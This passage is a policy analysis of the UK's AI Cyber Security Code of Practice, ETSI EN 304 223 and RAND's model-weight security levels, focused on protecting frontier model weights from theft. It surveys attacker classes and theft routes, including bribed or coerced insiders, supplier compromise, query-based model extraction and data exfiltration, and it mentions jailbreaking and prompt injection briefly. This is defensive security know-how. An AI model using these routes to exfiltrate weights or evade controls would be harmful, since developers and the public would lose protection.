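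The codes divide organisations by what they make and do, and none is specific to frontier AI. Elsewhere, the government uses the Cyber Essentials certificate to show that an organisation has taken minimum steps against the most common attacks, and the more thorough Cyber Assessment Framework for critical organisations, such as those that run national infrastructure. A similar higher level for frontier developers would have suited the codes' modular design. The government listed and set aside seven alternatives, including regulation, certification and an awareness campaign, but none was a code with more than one level.

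### What changed between the draft and the final Code

The draft came closer than the final Code to making companies think about who might attack them. Provision 3.1.2 of the draft required Developers to list in a document "adversarial motivations" and the attack routes that fit each one. A company with a valuable model would have had to write down, for example, that a rival might want the weights to avoid the cost of training, that a criminal group might want to run the model without its safeguards, and how each might get in.

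This would not have set an attacker level, because a Developer could have listed motives and routes without saying how skilled or well funded the attackers were. But an auditor could have asked to see the list, and a frontier developer would have found it awkward to defend one that left out foreign intelligence services.

DSIT removed the provision "to ensure the Code is not too prescriptive" and moved its content to the implementation guide, which nobody has to follow. This explanation is not very convincing, because the draft provision required a document but let the company decide its contents, and the final Code still requires several documents of that kind, such as the records of a system's design under 8.1.

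The draft code had no provision on protecting model weights. It had a provision on securing assets, which could include models, but weights appeared only in a note about the danger of loading files from an outside supplier. After the consultation, DSIT added provision 5.4.2 "to recognise the potential confidentiality of training data and model weights". It gave no other reason and did not mention theft or misuse.

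Several other changes affect how well the Code protects a model:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final Code, January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers' motives and routes | Developers shall list them (3.1.2) | Moved to the guide |
| Weights | No provision of their own | Developers shall protect them proportionately (5.4.2) |
| Access controls | Shall adopt them (6.1) | Shall evaluate them and identify measures (6.1) |
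| Controls against identified risks | Should seek to apply them (3.5) | Shall apply them, weighing cost (3.1.3) |
| Restoring a known good state | Shall be able to (5.3) | Should be able to (5.3.1) |
| Red teaming | Should be part of evaluations (9.2.2) | Replaced by advice to use independent testers (9.2.1) |
| Logging | Should log inputs and outputs (12.1) | Shall log system and user actions (12.1) |

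DSIT strengthened some provisions and weakened others. For someone worried about theft, the most unfortunate change is in provision 6.1. The draft required Developers and System Operators to "adopt appropriate access controls" for their models, data and training pipelines. DSIT said it had shortened the provision to focus it on AI, but it removed the requirement to adopt controls along with the general wording. The same revision added a separate provision for model weights, though it loosened the one on access to them.

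DSIT cut back the provisions on testing because some respondents found them too detailed, and because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The lack of a framework would also make it hard to write attacker levels into the Code, since a level means little without an accepted way to test against it.

### The law that was to cover frontier developers

The government intended frontier developers to face other requirements besides the Code. The Conservative government wrote in the call for views that the most powerful AI systems would in future need "a highly targeted set of binding measures", but that it first wanted to understand the evidence better. Labour, which had promised binding regulation in its manifesto, won the election during the consultation. In the foreword to the response, the new minister promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing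 the most powerful AI systems". The Code could therefore set a minimum for everyone, while legislation added requirements for those few companies.

It is less clear whether the law would have covered the theft of weights. DSIT said the law would build on the voluntary commitments companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and would give a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests frontier models. The Seoul commitments include investing in security to protect unreleased weights, so a law built on them could have required such investment, but DSIT did not say that it would.

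No bill has followed. The promise was already weaker in the King's Speech of July 2024, where the government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as the privacy association IAPP pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports no mention of further AI regulation among them.

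In the autumn, ministers seemed to reconsider. A government spokesperson said in September that "we should not assume" the existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A few weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

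In October the government put forward something narrower, the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mentioned earlier. Smith (2026), in the critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions for refusal. A frontier developer could be covered indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or data centre uses its model. Powers like these could let the government find out how well a company protects its weights, but the company would not learn from them what level of protection it needs.

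In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out ten gaps in the UK's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report has chapters on the lack of legal powers to get access to models, independent checks of safety claims, controls over training and internal use, and the power to stop a dangerous system. None of the ten headings is about protecting a model from theft.

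On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials reportedly fear that a new regulator could cost the AI Security Institute its early access to American models. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

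Reynolds's worry has some basis. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has a broad AI law and the UK does not, so the modest difference of four percentage points is a rough guide to how much such a law delays or reduces access, though other EU rules may explain part of it.

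### Similar weaknesses, different attackers

Even if DSIT is right that AI systems share most of their weaknesses, the organisations running them can face very different attackers. An online shop and a frontier developer might both have a server that lets in too many people. Whoever finds the shop's server is probably a criminal scanning the internet for customer records, who will move on if the first attempts fail. The frontier developer may face an intelligence service that is ready to spend years on the attack, recruit an employee and pay for an unknown software flaw. Both companies need access controls, but controls good enough for the shop could fail against the developer's attackers.

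An attack would also do different damage in each case. If the shop loses its customers' data, it can warn them and change its passwords. A developer whose weights are stolen can't get them back, and the people a thief harms with the model may have had no dealings with the company. How much security is enough depends partly on the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do, but the commissioned research did not compare AI systems on either. The risk assessment describes the impact of each vulnerability separately, regardless of whose system it is in.

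The point about complexity outside the model has a similar limit. It is a good reason to defend the whole system, and a thief who wants the weights will usually come through the surrounding software or staff. But how hard the thief will try depends on how good the model is.

The government can reasonably reply that a baseline is a minimum, and that nothing in the Code stops a frontier developer from doing far more. Threat modelling and "proportionate" protection are meant to grow with the risk, so the same requirement can mean little work for a shop and a great deal for a frontier developer. In early 2024 there were few publicly recorded real attacks on AI systems, and many organisations using AI had given its security little thought. A short list of requirements that many countries could adopt would help those organisations soonest, while Parliament dealt with the few leading AI companies.

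Most of this reasoning holds up. The baseline was a sensible document to write first, and dividing it into levels would have delayed it. The argument about proportionate protection is the weakest, because the Code leaves each company to decide what its protections should be proportionate to, and DSIT removed the one requirement that would have made Developers write down who might attack them and why. DSIT could also have drawn on RAND's security levels for model weights, which were published in May 2024 while the consultation was open.

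The rest of the reply depends on the promised law. Without it, frontier developers have the same minimum as everyone else, and the Code doesn't specify how far above it they should be. Reynolds's objection would apply as much to a British law on weight security as to one on testing, because nearly all the companies it would need to bind are foreign. An international standard avoids that problem, since a company in California can adopt it without any British law. The lack of a higher level for frontier developers in EN 304 223 therefore matters more than it would have if Parliament had acted.

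## How to apply the standard and show conformance

The 72 provisions follow the life of an AI system from design to disposal, but the order below is more practical. For example, threat modelling comes under Principle 3 and the asset inventory under Principle 5, even though a company can't work out who might attack its assets until it knows what they are. The order below assumes that the company already knows which roles it holds.

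| Step | Code | EN 304 223 | Evidence worth keeping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the assets | 5.1 | 5.2.1-1 | A dated inventory that includes every copy of the weights |
| Model the threats | 3.1, 3.1.1 | 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-1.1 | The threat model and the date of each revision |
| Weigh the risks | 3.1.3 | 5.1.3-1.3 | Risk scores, the risks accepted and who accepted them |
| Protect weights and confidential data | 5.4.2 | 5.2.1-4.2 | The protections chosen and what they are proportionate to |
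| Control access, separate environments | 6.1, 6.3 | 5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-3 | A list of the people and programs that can reach each asset |
| Test | 9.1, 9.2 | 5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2 | The scope, the results and the testers' names |
| Log | 12.1 | 5.4.2-1 | The logs and the rules for keeping them |
| Prepare for incidents | 5.3, 6.5 | 5.2.1-3, 5.2.2-5 | The plans and a record of the last rehearsal |

Neither document prescribes the evidence in the last column, but an outside checker would probably ask to see it.

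A company can find advice on each step in Sotiropoulos's guide to the Code or in ETSI's later guide, which is largely the same text. Both use the same four scenarios, named Chatbot App, ML (machine learning) Fraud Detection, LLM (large language model) Provider and Open-Access LLM.

Two of these scenarios are worth following through all the steps, because the companies have the same requirements but very different things to lose. The mid-size fraud-detection company fine-tunes an openly available model on transaction data, and the LLM provider sells access to its own model, which handles text, audio and images. The guides do not specify how capable that model is, so we assume it is among the best in the world.

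### Listing assets and modelling threats

ETSI recommends a central inventory of datasets, models, software, hardware and settings. The fraud-detection company keeps a register of each model's version, source, training data and any later retraining. ETSI advises the LLM provider to do the same.

That register has no column for where each copy of a model is or who can read it. The fraud-detection company can probably manage without one. The LLM provider may have copies of its weights on the training machines, in storage, on the servers that answer users and in several backups. A thief needs only one of them, so the provider would do better to list copies rather than models.

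For provision 3.1, ETSI advises companies to describe each threat in detail, estimate its likelihood and impact, and match it with countermeasures from a public catalogue. It mainly suggests the AI Exchange, from the software security foundation OWASP, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE.

The fraud-detection company should cover its development environment as well as the live system. The threats ETSI lists for development include poisoned training data, tampering with the model, and model files that run an attacker's code when opened. Threats to the live system include extraction, in which an attacker rebuilds a model by sending it many queries, and inputs crafted to evade detection.

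The LLM provider should follow the same approach, with more attention to risks such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and to the "safety, ethical, social, and regulatory consequences". That wording could cover harm to outsiders, but neither company's list includes someone breaking into the network and copying the weights, even though ETSI names model theft as a common threat early in the guide.

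Both guides also advise companies to tie threat modelling to launch decisions. At the fraud-detection company, nobody may deploy a system without a threat model. At the LLM provider, a panel from several disciplines reviews the threat model before approval. ETSI exempts small organisations from this and suggests free templates.

A catalogue of attacks helps a company work out how someone might attack, but not who would. To estimate how likely an attack is, the company also needs some idea of who might try it and what resources they have. ETSI's requirements don't name an attacker, so each company chooses which attackers to assume, usually without an outsider checking the choice.

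The guides offer little help with that choice. DSIT said it had moved the draft Code's list of attackers' motives into the implementation guide, but Sotiropoulos's entry for 3.1 has no such list. In an annex, ETSI is doubtful about the idea because assessments of motivation "are often inaccurate before the act".

A company can estimate an attacker's means without knowing their motives. The annex refers readers to ETSI's general threat analysis method, TS 102 165-1, which rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it would take. A company could rate attacks on its model weights this way and record the most demanding one it intends to withstand.

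In the guide's entry for 2.2, ETSI recommends that the LLM provider, though not the fraud-detection company, also use MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used against ordinary computer networks. ATT&CK includes profiles of known hacking groups, some of them backed by states, so it is a good starting point for a list of attackers.

### Weighing the risks

Provision 3.1.3 lets System Operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. To apply it, ETSI suggests scoring each risk by likelihood and impact, then setting priorities according to that tolerance.

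In ETSI's examples, the same attack gets different scores in different settings. Instructions hidden in a document are a high risk for a recruitment chatbot but a low risk for one that summarises internal papers. The fraud-detection company gives a high score to attacks that would let costly fraudulent transactions through. The only high risk ETSI names for the LLM provider is copyright violation, because it could lead to legal liability.

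These priorities are sensible, but they concern money that a company or its customers would lose and leave out harm to everyone else. A simple calculation shows how much this omission can matter.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the LLM provider thinks there is a 4% chance each year that someone will steal its weights. A new control, such as moving the weights to isolated machines, would cut the chance to 1% and cost £30m a year. A theft would cost the company £400m in lost business and everyone else £4bn, for example through fraud and cyber attacks carried out with the stolen model.

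| | The company's own losses | Everyone's losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from one theft | £400m | £4.4bn |
| Average saving per year (3% of the loss) | £12m | £132m |
| Cost of the control per year | £30m | £30m |
| Net effect per year | £18m worse off | £102m better off |

A company that counts only its own losses would reject the control, although society would gain more than four times the control's cost. Provision 3.1.3 allows that decision because the company has identified the risk, considered the cost and applied its own risk tolerance.

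The result depends on the company counting harm to outsiders, but not on the £4bn being accurate. The control pays for itself once the total loss from a theft reaches £1bn, because 3% of £1bn is £30m. The company's own loss accounts for £400m of that, so harm to others needs to be only £600m, or 15% of the £4bn.

A company might still buy the control. Most companies would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, so a cautious board might spend £30m to save an average of £12m. The prospect of lawsuits or new regulation would also make some of the harm to others a cost for the company. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so a start-up facing a multi-billion-pound claim might disregard most of it.

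The 4% estimate also depends on the threat model. Suppose three of the four percentage points come from a foreign intelligence service, and the control works only against that service. A company that left the service out of its threat model would estimate the risk at 1% and conclude that the control saves nothing, even if it counted every pound of harm to other people.

Provision 3.1.3 applies only to System Operators, and the LLM provider is one. The provider is also a Developer, so it needs "proportionate" protections for its weights under 5.4.2. An assessor could argue that 5.4.2 is a separate and stricter test, in which cost matters less. But a company could just as easily argue that "proportionate" means worth the money.

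### Protecting the weights

For 5.4.2, the guides refer back to their general examples on sensitive data, and ETSI gives the fraud-detection company and the LLM provider nearly the same advice throughout. The LLM provider's entries on restricting access to data, monitoring its use, controlling access to models and separating environments either refer back to the fraud-detection company's or recommend something similar.

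ETSI recommends even the strongest measure, an isolated enclave for the weights, to both the LLM provider (under 5.2) and the fraud-detection company (under 12.3). The enclave protects the stored copy, but not the copies that the LLM provider has to load on its servers to answer users.

ETSI suggests alerts for high-volume downloads only in the open-access scenario, which describes a small organisation that in one version plans to publish its model anyway. The LLM provider needs these alerts far more, because the weights of a large model take up a lot of space and an unusually large download is a good sign that someone is stealing them.

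If the guides don't distinguish between the two companies, the distinction has to come from their threat models. The table below is an invented example of how that could work.

| Attacker listed in the threat model | Likely route to the model | Protections that follow | Which company lists them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudster who wants to know what gets past the model | Repeated queries | Rate limits, broad risk bands instead of exact scores | Fraud detection |
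| Criminal looking for anything to sell | A stolen password | Multi-factor authentication, access by job role, encryption | Both |
| Rival company | A bribed employee | Two people to approve any access to the weights, alerts for large transfers | LLM provider |
| Foreign intelligence service | A recruited employee, a tampered supplier or an unknown software flaw | Very few copies on isolated machines, staff vetting, tight limits on outgoing data | LLM provider |

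The fraud-detection company has weights worth protecting, although it started from a public model. A fraudster with a copy of the finished model could test transactions on it until one passed, without setting off any alerts. But few people would spend millions of pounds to get it, and the company can respond to a theft by retraining the model, so the first two rows are probably enough.

The LLM provider needs the last three rows. If it leaves the rival and the intelligence service out of its list of threats, only the second row remains, and its protections end up close to those of the fraud-detection company. It could defend them as proportionate to the threats it listed, and they would match much of ETSI's advice for a company of its kind. The provider could claim to meet 5.4.2 whether or not it lists those two attackers.

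### Controlling access and separating environments

Provision 6.1 only covers identifying measures, but ETSI describes controls to put in place. It recommends giving people only the access their job needs, including in research environments. At the fraud-detection company, data scientists can access the training data and engineers can tune the model.

ETSI wants strict permissions and approvals for automated processes as well as people. A program that automatically moves models between machines can also copy them, and an attacker who takes control of the program gets the same access.

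For 6.3, ETSI recommends separate environments for development, testing and live use. The fraud-detection company develops with anonymised or artificial transactions, and an automated process moves a tested model into the live system once someone approves it. This works well because the company needs the sensitive transactions in only one environment.

Separating environments does less to protect an LLM provider's weights, because researchers and the live service both need them. The company has to control what can leave each environment as well as who can enter it.

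### Testing, logging and preparing for incidents

ETSI advises companies to base their testing on the threat model. This is good practice, but an attacker missing from the threat model will usually be missing from the tests too.

The fraud-detection company tests whether crafted transactions can evade the model, and checks its application, APIs and platform. ETSI's list for the LLM provider covers robustness, extraction through queries, memorised training data, bias, ethical violations and jailbreaking. ETSI also recommends outside testers, including for the platform and its APIs. None of the examples has a team try to steal the model weights.

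A company worried about theft can commission a test of that threat. It then has to decide how much time the testers get, whether they may pretend to be employees and whether they start with a working account. In making these decisions, the company is in effect choosing an attacker level. A week-long test from outside and a six-month test with an insider's access could both count towards the testing requirement in 9.1, though the company would learn very different things about its defences from each.

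For logging under 12.1, ETSI suggests that the fraud-detection company record access attempts, predictions and flagged transactions. The LLM provider's list covers model changes, deployments and usage data. The provider should also log every time a person or program reads the weights. For critical systems, ETSI recommends storing logs where nobody can overwrite them, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence.

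How long to keep the logs also depends on the attacker. In ETSI's examples, the chatbot company keeps them for a year and the open-access organisation for six months, while the LLM provider sets a period based on its legal and contractual obligations. A patient intruder may go unnoticed for longer than these periods. If the company has already deleted the logs of the first break-in, it may never learn how the intruder got in or what they took.

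The guides' incident plans mostly cover attacks that disrupt a system or make it misbehave. When the fraud-detection company sees a 20% jump in fraud signals, it isolates its recent training data, finds the anomalies and goes back to an earlier version of the model. The LLM provider plans for jailbreaking, misuse and overload by restricting access, switching to a backup model and auditing usage.

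Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't help if its weights have been stolen. A plan for theft would need to cover how to identify the stolen model, whom to warn and how others might misuse it. Recovery plans can also add to the risk of theft. ETSI suggests keeping past versions and weight files so that the LLM provider can recover quickly, but each copy also needs protecting.

### How to check conformance

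ETSI says its guide can help in drawing up a test plan, but TS 104 216 is meant to provide the method for checking conformance, and ETSI does not appear to have published it yet. It is therefore not publicly known what TS 104 216 will test, how, or how strong an attack the tests will simulate. EN 304 223 lists it only as an informative reference, so even after publication a company could use another method and still claim conformance, as long as it stated which one.

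ETSI's specification for assessing consumer devices, TS 103 701, gives some idea of what to expect. It breaks each provision of the consumer device standard, EN 303 645, into test cases. The manufacturer fills in a form stating which provisions the device supports and gives the laboratory technical details of how it works. The laboratory then checks whether the described design meets each provision and tests whether the device matches the description.

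This suits requirements with a clear right answer. To check the ban on universal default passwords, a laboratory can read the manufacturer's description of how it generates passwords and then inspect some devices. The device standard's focus on elementary attacks also gives laboratories a rough idea of how much effort to put into tests that involve an attack.

Much of the AI standard could work in the same way. An assessor can confirm that an inventory exists, compare it with what is on the network and check that the company's website has a vulnerability policy. Provision 5.4.2 is much harder to assess, because the assessor would need to know what the protections should be proportionate to, and EN 304 223 does not describe the attacks it is meant to counter.

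To deal with this, ETSI could have assessors check that a company's protections follow from its own threat model, in which case the LLM provider that ignored intelligence services would pass. Or it could set a minimum strength of attack for the tests, which would be far more informative but would introduce an attacker level through the test specification. The first seems more likely, since the provisions leave these decisions to companies.

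Until TS 104 216 is available, a company that wants to claim conformance has to write its own method. A reasonable method would be to go through the 49 provisions that contain a "shall", explain why any of them do not apply, and record what the assessor looked at for each of the others, including whether the assessor read a policy, inspected a server's settings or attacked the server. For provision 6.1, reading a document could show that the company had evaluated its access controls, but only an inspection would show that it had put any in place.

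### Certification and uptake

Public evidence of uptake comes mainly from national standards bodies, which have to adopt EN 304 223, so their adoption shows little about demand. There does not appear to be a public register of companies or systems certified against the standard, or a survey of how many companies follow it, though some may well do so privately. Certificates would also be hard to compare, because there is no agreed assessment method.

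The guides still encourage companies to ask for evidence. Under 2.7, ETSI tells three of its four example companies to ask their suppliers to show that they follow the specification. The fourth, a small open-access organisation, should also ask, but if its suppliers have no such evidence, it can read their ordinary documentation and write down its conclusions. Many larger buyers will probably have to do the same for now.

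The government would like independent companies to do more of this checking. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses the challenges facing a market for outside assurance and how the government might support it. This suggests DSIT did not think the market was ready in September 2025, a few months before ETSI adopted the standard.

EN 304 223 does not appear to be harmonised under EU law, and there is little sign of companies using it to show compliance with the AI Act. ETSI's work on the Act is a separate project. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee that wrote EN 304 223, lists a report, TR 104 065, that looks for gaps between the standards the Act calls for and ETSI's work programme.

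ETSI also warns in its guide that companies following the specification still have to meet their other legal obligations. Some of the paperwork should be reusable, since a company preparing for the Act's cybersecurity requirements will also need risk assessments, test results and logs.

### How to read a claim of conformance

When the standard came out, Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* quoted Cadzow as saying that organisations could have "full confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy, and secure by design". That level of confidence is much more than conformance can justify.

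If a company's claim of conformance is true, the company knows what AI assets it has and has analysed the threats to them. It has reviewed who can reach its models, tested its systems before release, kept logs and prepared for incidents. This is useful to know about a supplier, especially one that handles customers' data. The claim also gives a buyer specific grounds for complaint if the supplier has not done these things.

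The claim doesn't reveal whether anyone reads the logs or whether the testers were independent, because both are recommendations. Nor does it reveal which attackers the company had in mind. A buyer who wants to know more could ask:

- Which document does the claim refer to, and which of the company's systems does it cover?
- Which provisions did the company treat as not applicable, and why?
- Who did the checking, when, and did they attack the system or only read about it?
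- Which kinds of attacker are in the threat model, and which did the company decide not to defend against?
- If there are confidential weights, what did the company measure "proportionate" against, and did it count harm to people outside the company?

Some suppliers will reasonably refuse to share their threat model because it would help an attacker find their weak points. But a supplier can usually name the kinds of attacker it has planned for without describing its defences, and it can let an independent assessor read the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

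## How to set weight security by the attacker it must stop

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, defines security levels by the attacker each is meant to stop. A developer decides who must not get its model's weights, finds the level meant to stop them, and compares its own defences with the measures listed for that level.

The report covers only the theft of weights from frontier models. It leaves out attacks that corrupt a model, such as data poisoning, and models whose developers have published the weights. It also leaves out a model's design, because an engineer can memorize it and many more people need to know it. Protecting the weights alone therefore doesn't stop a rival with enough computing power from training its own model from a stolen design.

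### How RAND built the scale

The report's recommendations are based mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments' national security bodies and six in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The people who best understood the companies' defences therefore helped to decide what counts as good security.

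The work had four steps. The authors first defined five classes of attacking operation, OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for "operational capacity". They then listed routes for stealing weights. They included a route if there was evidence that it had been used, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said they knew of cases that had never become public.

Next, the authors scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, and revised the scores with the experts over several rounds and in workshops. They then assigned protective measures to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A measure normally belongs to the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding by the route it blocks. They later adjusted the lists by discussion, so the scores alone don't determine the levels.

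### The five classes of attacker

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget, up to | Routes with more than a 20% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who try every target at once | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | 10 of 38 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | 15 |
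| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 29 |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 37 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 38 |

The last column is a count of the scores in RAND's table of routes. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other routes to steal them. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, so they don't show how a well-defended developer would do.

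The budgets understate what states can do. Agencies in OC4 and OC5 also have legal cover, access to communications networks, and tools left over from earlier operations. In RAND's example, an unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it again for much less.

OC3, the most mixed class, includes both a ten-person criminal team with no access to the company and a disgruntled senior researcher with no budget. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

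The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer can therefore face an OC4 attack even if it is not a top priority for any state.

### The 38 routes

RAND (2024) sorts the routes into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights
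- attacks specific to AI, such as rebuilding a model from its answers
- eavesdropping, and reaching networks that have no outside connection
- getting physical access to machines
- attacking suppliers
- recruiting, threatening or planting people

Most of these attacks are familiar to any security team. Tricking staff into giving up access scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for every class from OC3 up. Rebuilding the model through queries scores 1 for the first three classes and only 3 for OC5. A developer that concentrates on attacks specific to AI could therefore leave much easier routes open.

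The number of workable routes nearly doubles between OC2 and OC3, from 15 to 29. The scores for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 to 4. Nine more routes are workable only for states, including planting a trained candidate in a job, putting pressure on the company through an investor, and armed break-in. (Nine is the count in RAND's table; the count is eight in its text and "about a dozen" in its summary.) Even for OC5, seizing the building by military force scores only 2.

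Strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another. In one real attack that RAND cites, hackers got into the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows how five kinds of measure change.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
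| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the weights are | Mostly in a cloud provider's data centres | Only on servers | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate machines | An isolated network or special sealed hardware |
| Limits on outgoing data | None | None | On researchers who run their own code on the weights | On every connection, enforced by hardware | At most 50GB a month from the isolated network |
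| Testing | Internal review once a year | Outside testers | Elite outside team with employee credentials | Outside team with experience of foreign intelligence services | Own team also hunts for unknown flaws |
| Security staff | Can be one person | Someone on call at all times | At least two dozen, or 5% of all staff if that is more | About 100 | No new figure |
| Independent layers of defence | No requirement | No requirement | Two | Four | Eight |

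**SL1** should stop amateurs. It consists of ordinary good practice, such as encryption, multi-factor authentication, software updates within about two weeks and a log of who opened the weights. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

**SL2** should stop most opportunistic professionals. The company now has to find every copy of the weights on its network and apply the same rules to all of them. Staff need a physical security key to reach the weights, and the system stores a record that nobody can edit. An accredited outside firm has to test the defences. At this level, RAND mainly wants the company to do the basics everywhere.

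**SL3** should stop crime syndicates and insiders. Even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. They have to use software that makes copying difficult, or work on an isolated machine in a room where they can't bring in or take out storage devices. RAND suggests limits of 100 people with restricted access, 50 with access to the isolated network and 20 who can make copies. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models break these rules because they need the full weights.

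Another option is to let researchers run any code they like but limit how much data can come out. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, and an allowance of 1GB a month per researcher for up to 50 accounts. These examples are inconsistent for a 1TB model, where 1% is 10GB a year but 50 accounts could take out 600GB.

The difference matters because a thief may not need the whole file. Weights still work fairly well after compression, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself, so RAND advises planning as if the file were a tenth of its size or less. A 1TB model would then count as 100GB, which one corrupt researcher limited to 1GB a month would need more than eight years to take. An intruder controlling all 50 accounts would need two months. It would be safer to set the total limit first and divide it among the researchers.

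**SL4** should stop most ordinary operations by states. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. Low-capacity cables and other physical limits restrict what leaves the protected machines, and specialised chips that can't run arbitrary code handle every connection. Staff can't bring phones near the machines.

RAND also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that other software can't read. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail the strict software review because they rely on so much outside code.

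RAND's example of a hardware limit at SL4 is 5% of the weights' size per year over all connections, or 50GB for a 1TB model. If one installation served 100 million people, each could receive 500 bytes a year, or about 80 words. A large service would need many separate installations or a looser limit. RAND says setting the right threshold needs more research.

**SL5** should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND is more cautious about this level, saying an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, while SL1 to SL4 systems "can likely thwart" theirs. Training and much of the research would move to a network with no outside connection. Armed guards would protect it, nobody could work there alone, and staff would inspect the equipment for tampering about once a week.

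A company can't serve the public from a network like that. RAND therefore proposes a sealed device, modelled on the hardware that protects important encryption keys, that holds the weights and answers queries but has no function for releasing the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing version and concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible".

### A bribed employee at each level

An outsider may bribe an engineer for a copy of the weights, an attack that scores 4 for OC3 and OC4 and 5 for OC5. The engineer may not know who is paying, or even that the payment is a bribe, because an attacker can pose as a campaigner for openness or as a company paying people to try a new product, as RAND points out. Loyalty to the employer is therefore weaker protection than it seems.

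At SL1, an engineer on the right team can probably open the weights and copy them to a company laptop. The system logs the access, but RAND asks only that the company examine the logs after a breach.

At SL2, the copy has to stay on approved servers, and the engineer can't erase the record of having opened it. But the whole development team can still have access, and the engineer's account and security key are genuine. RAND says SL2 doesn't account for insiders, which it calls one of the biggest risks at this level.

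The engineer's position changes most at SL3, where no employee can simply read the file. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy, and no one can change the access-control software alone. The company also screens people with access every six months and trains their colleagues to report worrying behaviour. According to a US defence department study that RAND cites, people had noticed warning signs in almost 40% of cases where an employee was later convicted of taking data.

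A state agency with 100 people and a year could recruit two employees instead of one. At SL4, even two people together can't reach the machines without further approval. A proposed change to the access software has to wait, for example for 24 hours, so that others can see and block it. If the two employees get past these controls, the hardware limit still slows the copying. RAND also recommends vetting investors and monitoring people with direct access, on the model of the US Personnel Reliability Program.

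At the highest level, a state might threaten the engineer's family instead of offering money. SL5 adds physical protection and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material. If the model runs inside the sealed device that RAND proposes, the engineer cannot extract the weights, willingly or under threat.

### Cost, time and confidence

RAND does not price the levels but says that cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next. An organisation can meet SL1 with one security person but needs about 100 for SL4, which gives some idea of the increase. The higher levels also slow down research. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news story on the two leading American developers, likewise says that stronger security could cost them heavily.

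RAND picked eight urgent measures and thought frontier developers could complete most of them within about a year. They included reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access, setting up a programme against insider threats, and hiring outside testers to imitate realistic attackers. The measures against the strongest states might take around five years. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending on the next, but a company that has to move up several levels quickly should start the slowest work early.

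RAND's confidence falls as the attacker gets stronger. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, and others ineffective and very disruptive.

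Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their judgement may be the best evidence available, but outsiders can't check it. The scores are also rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes.

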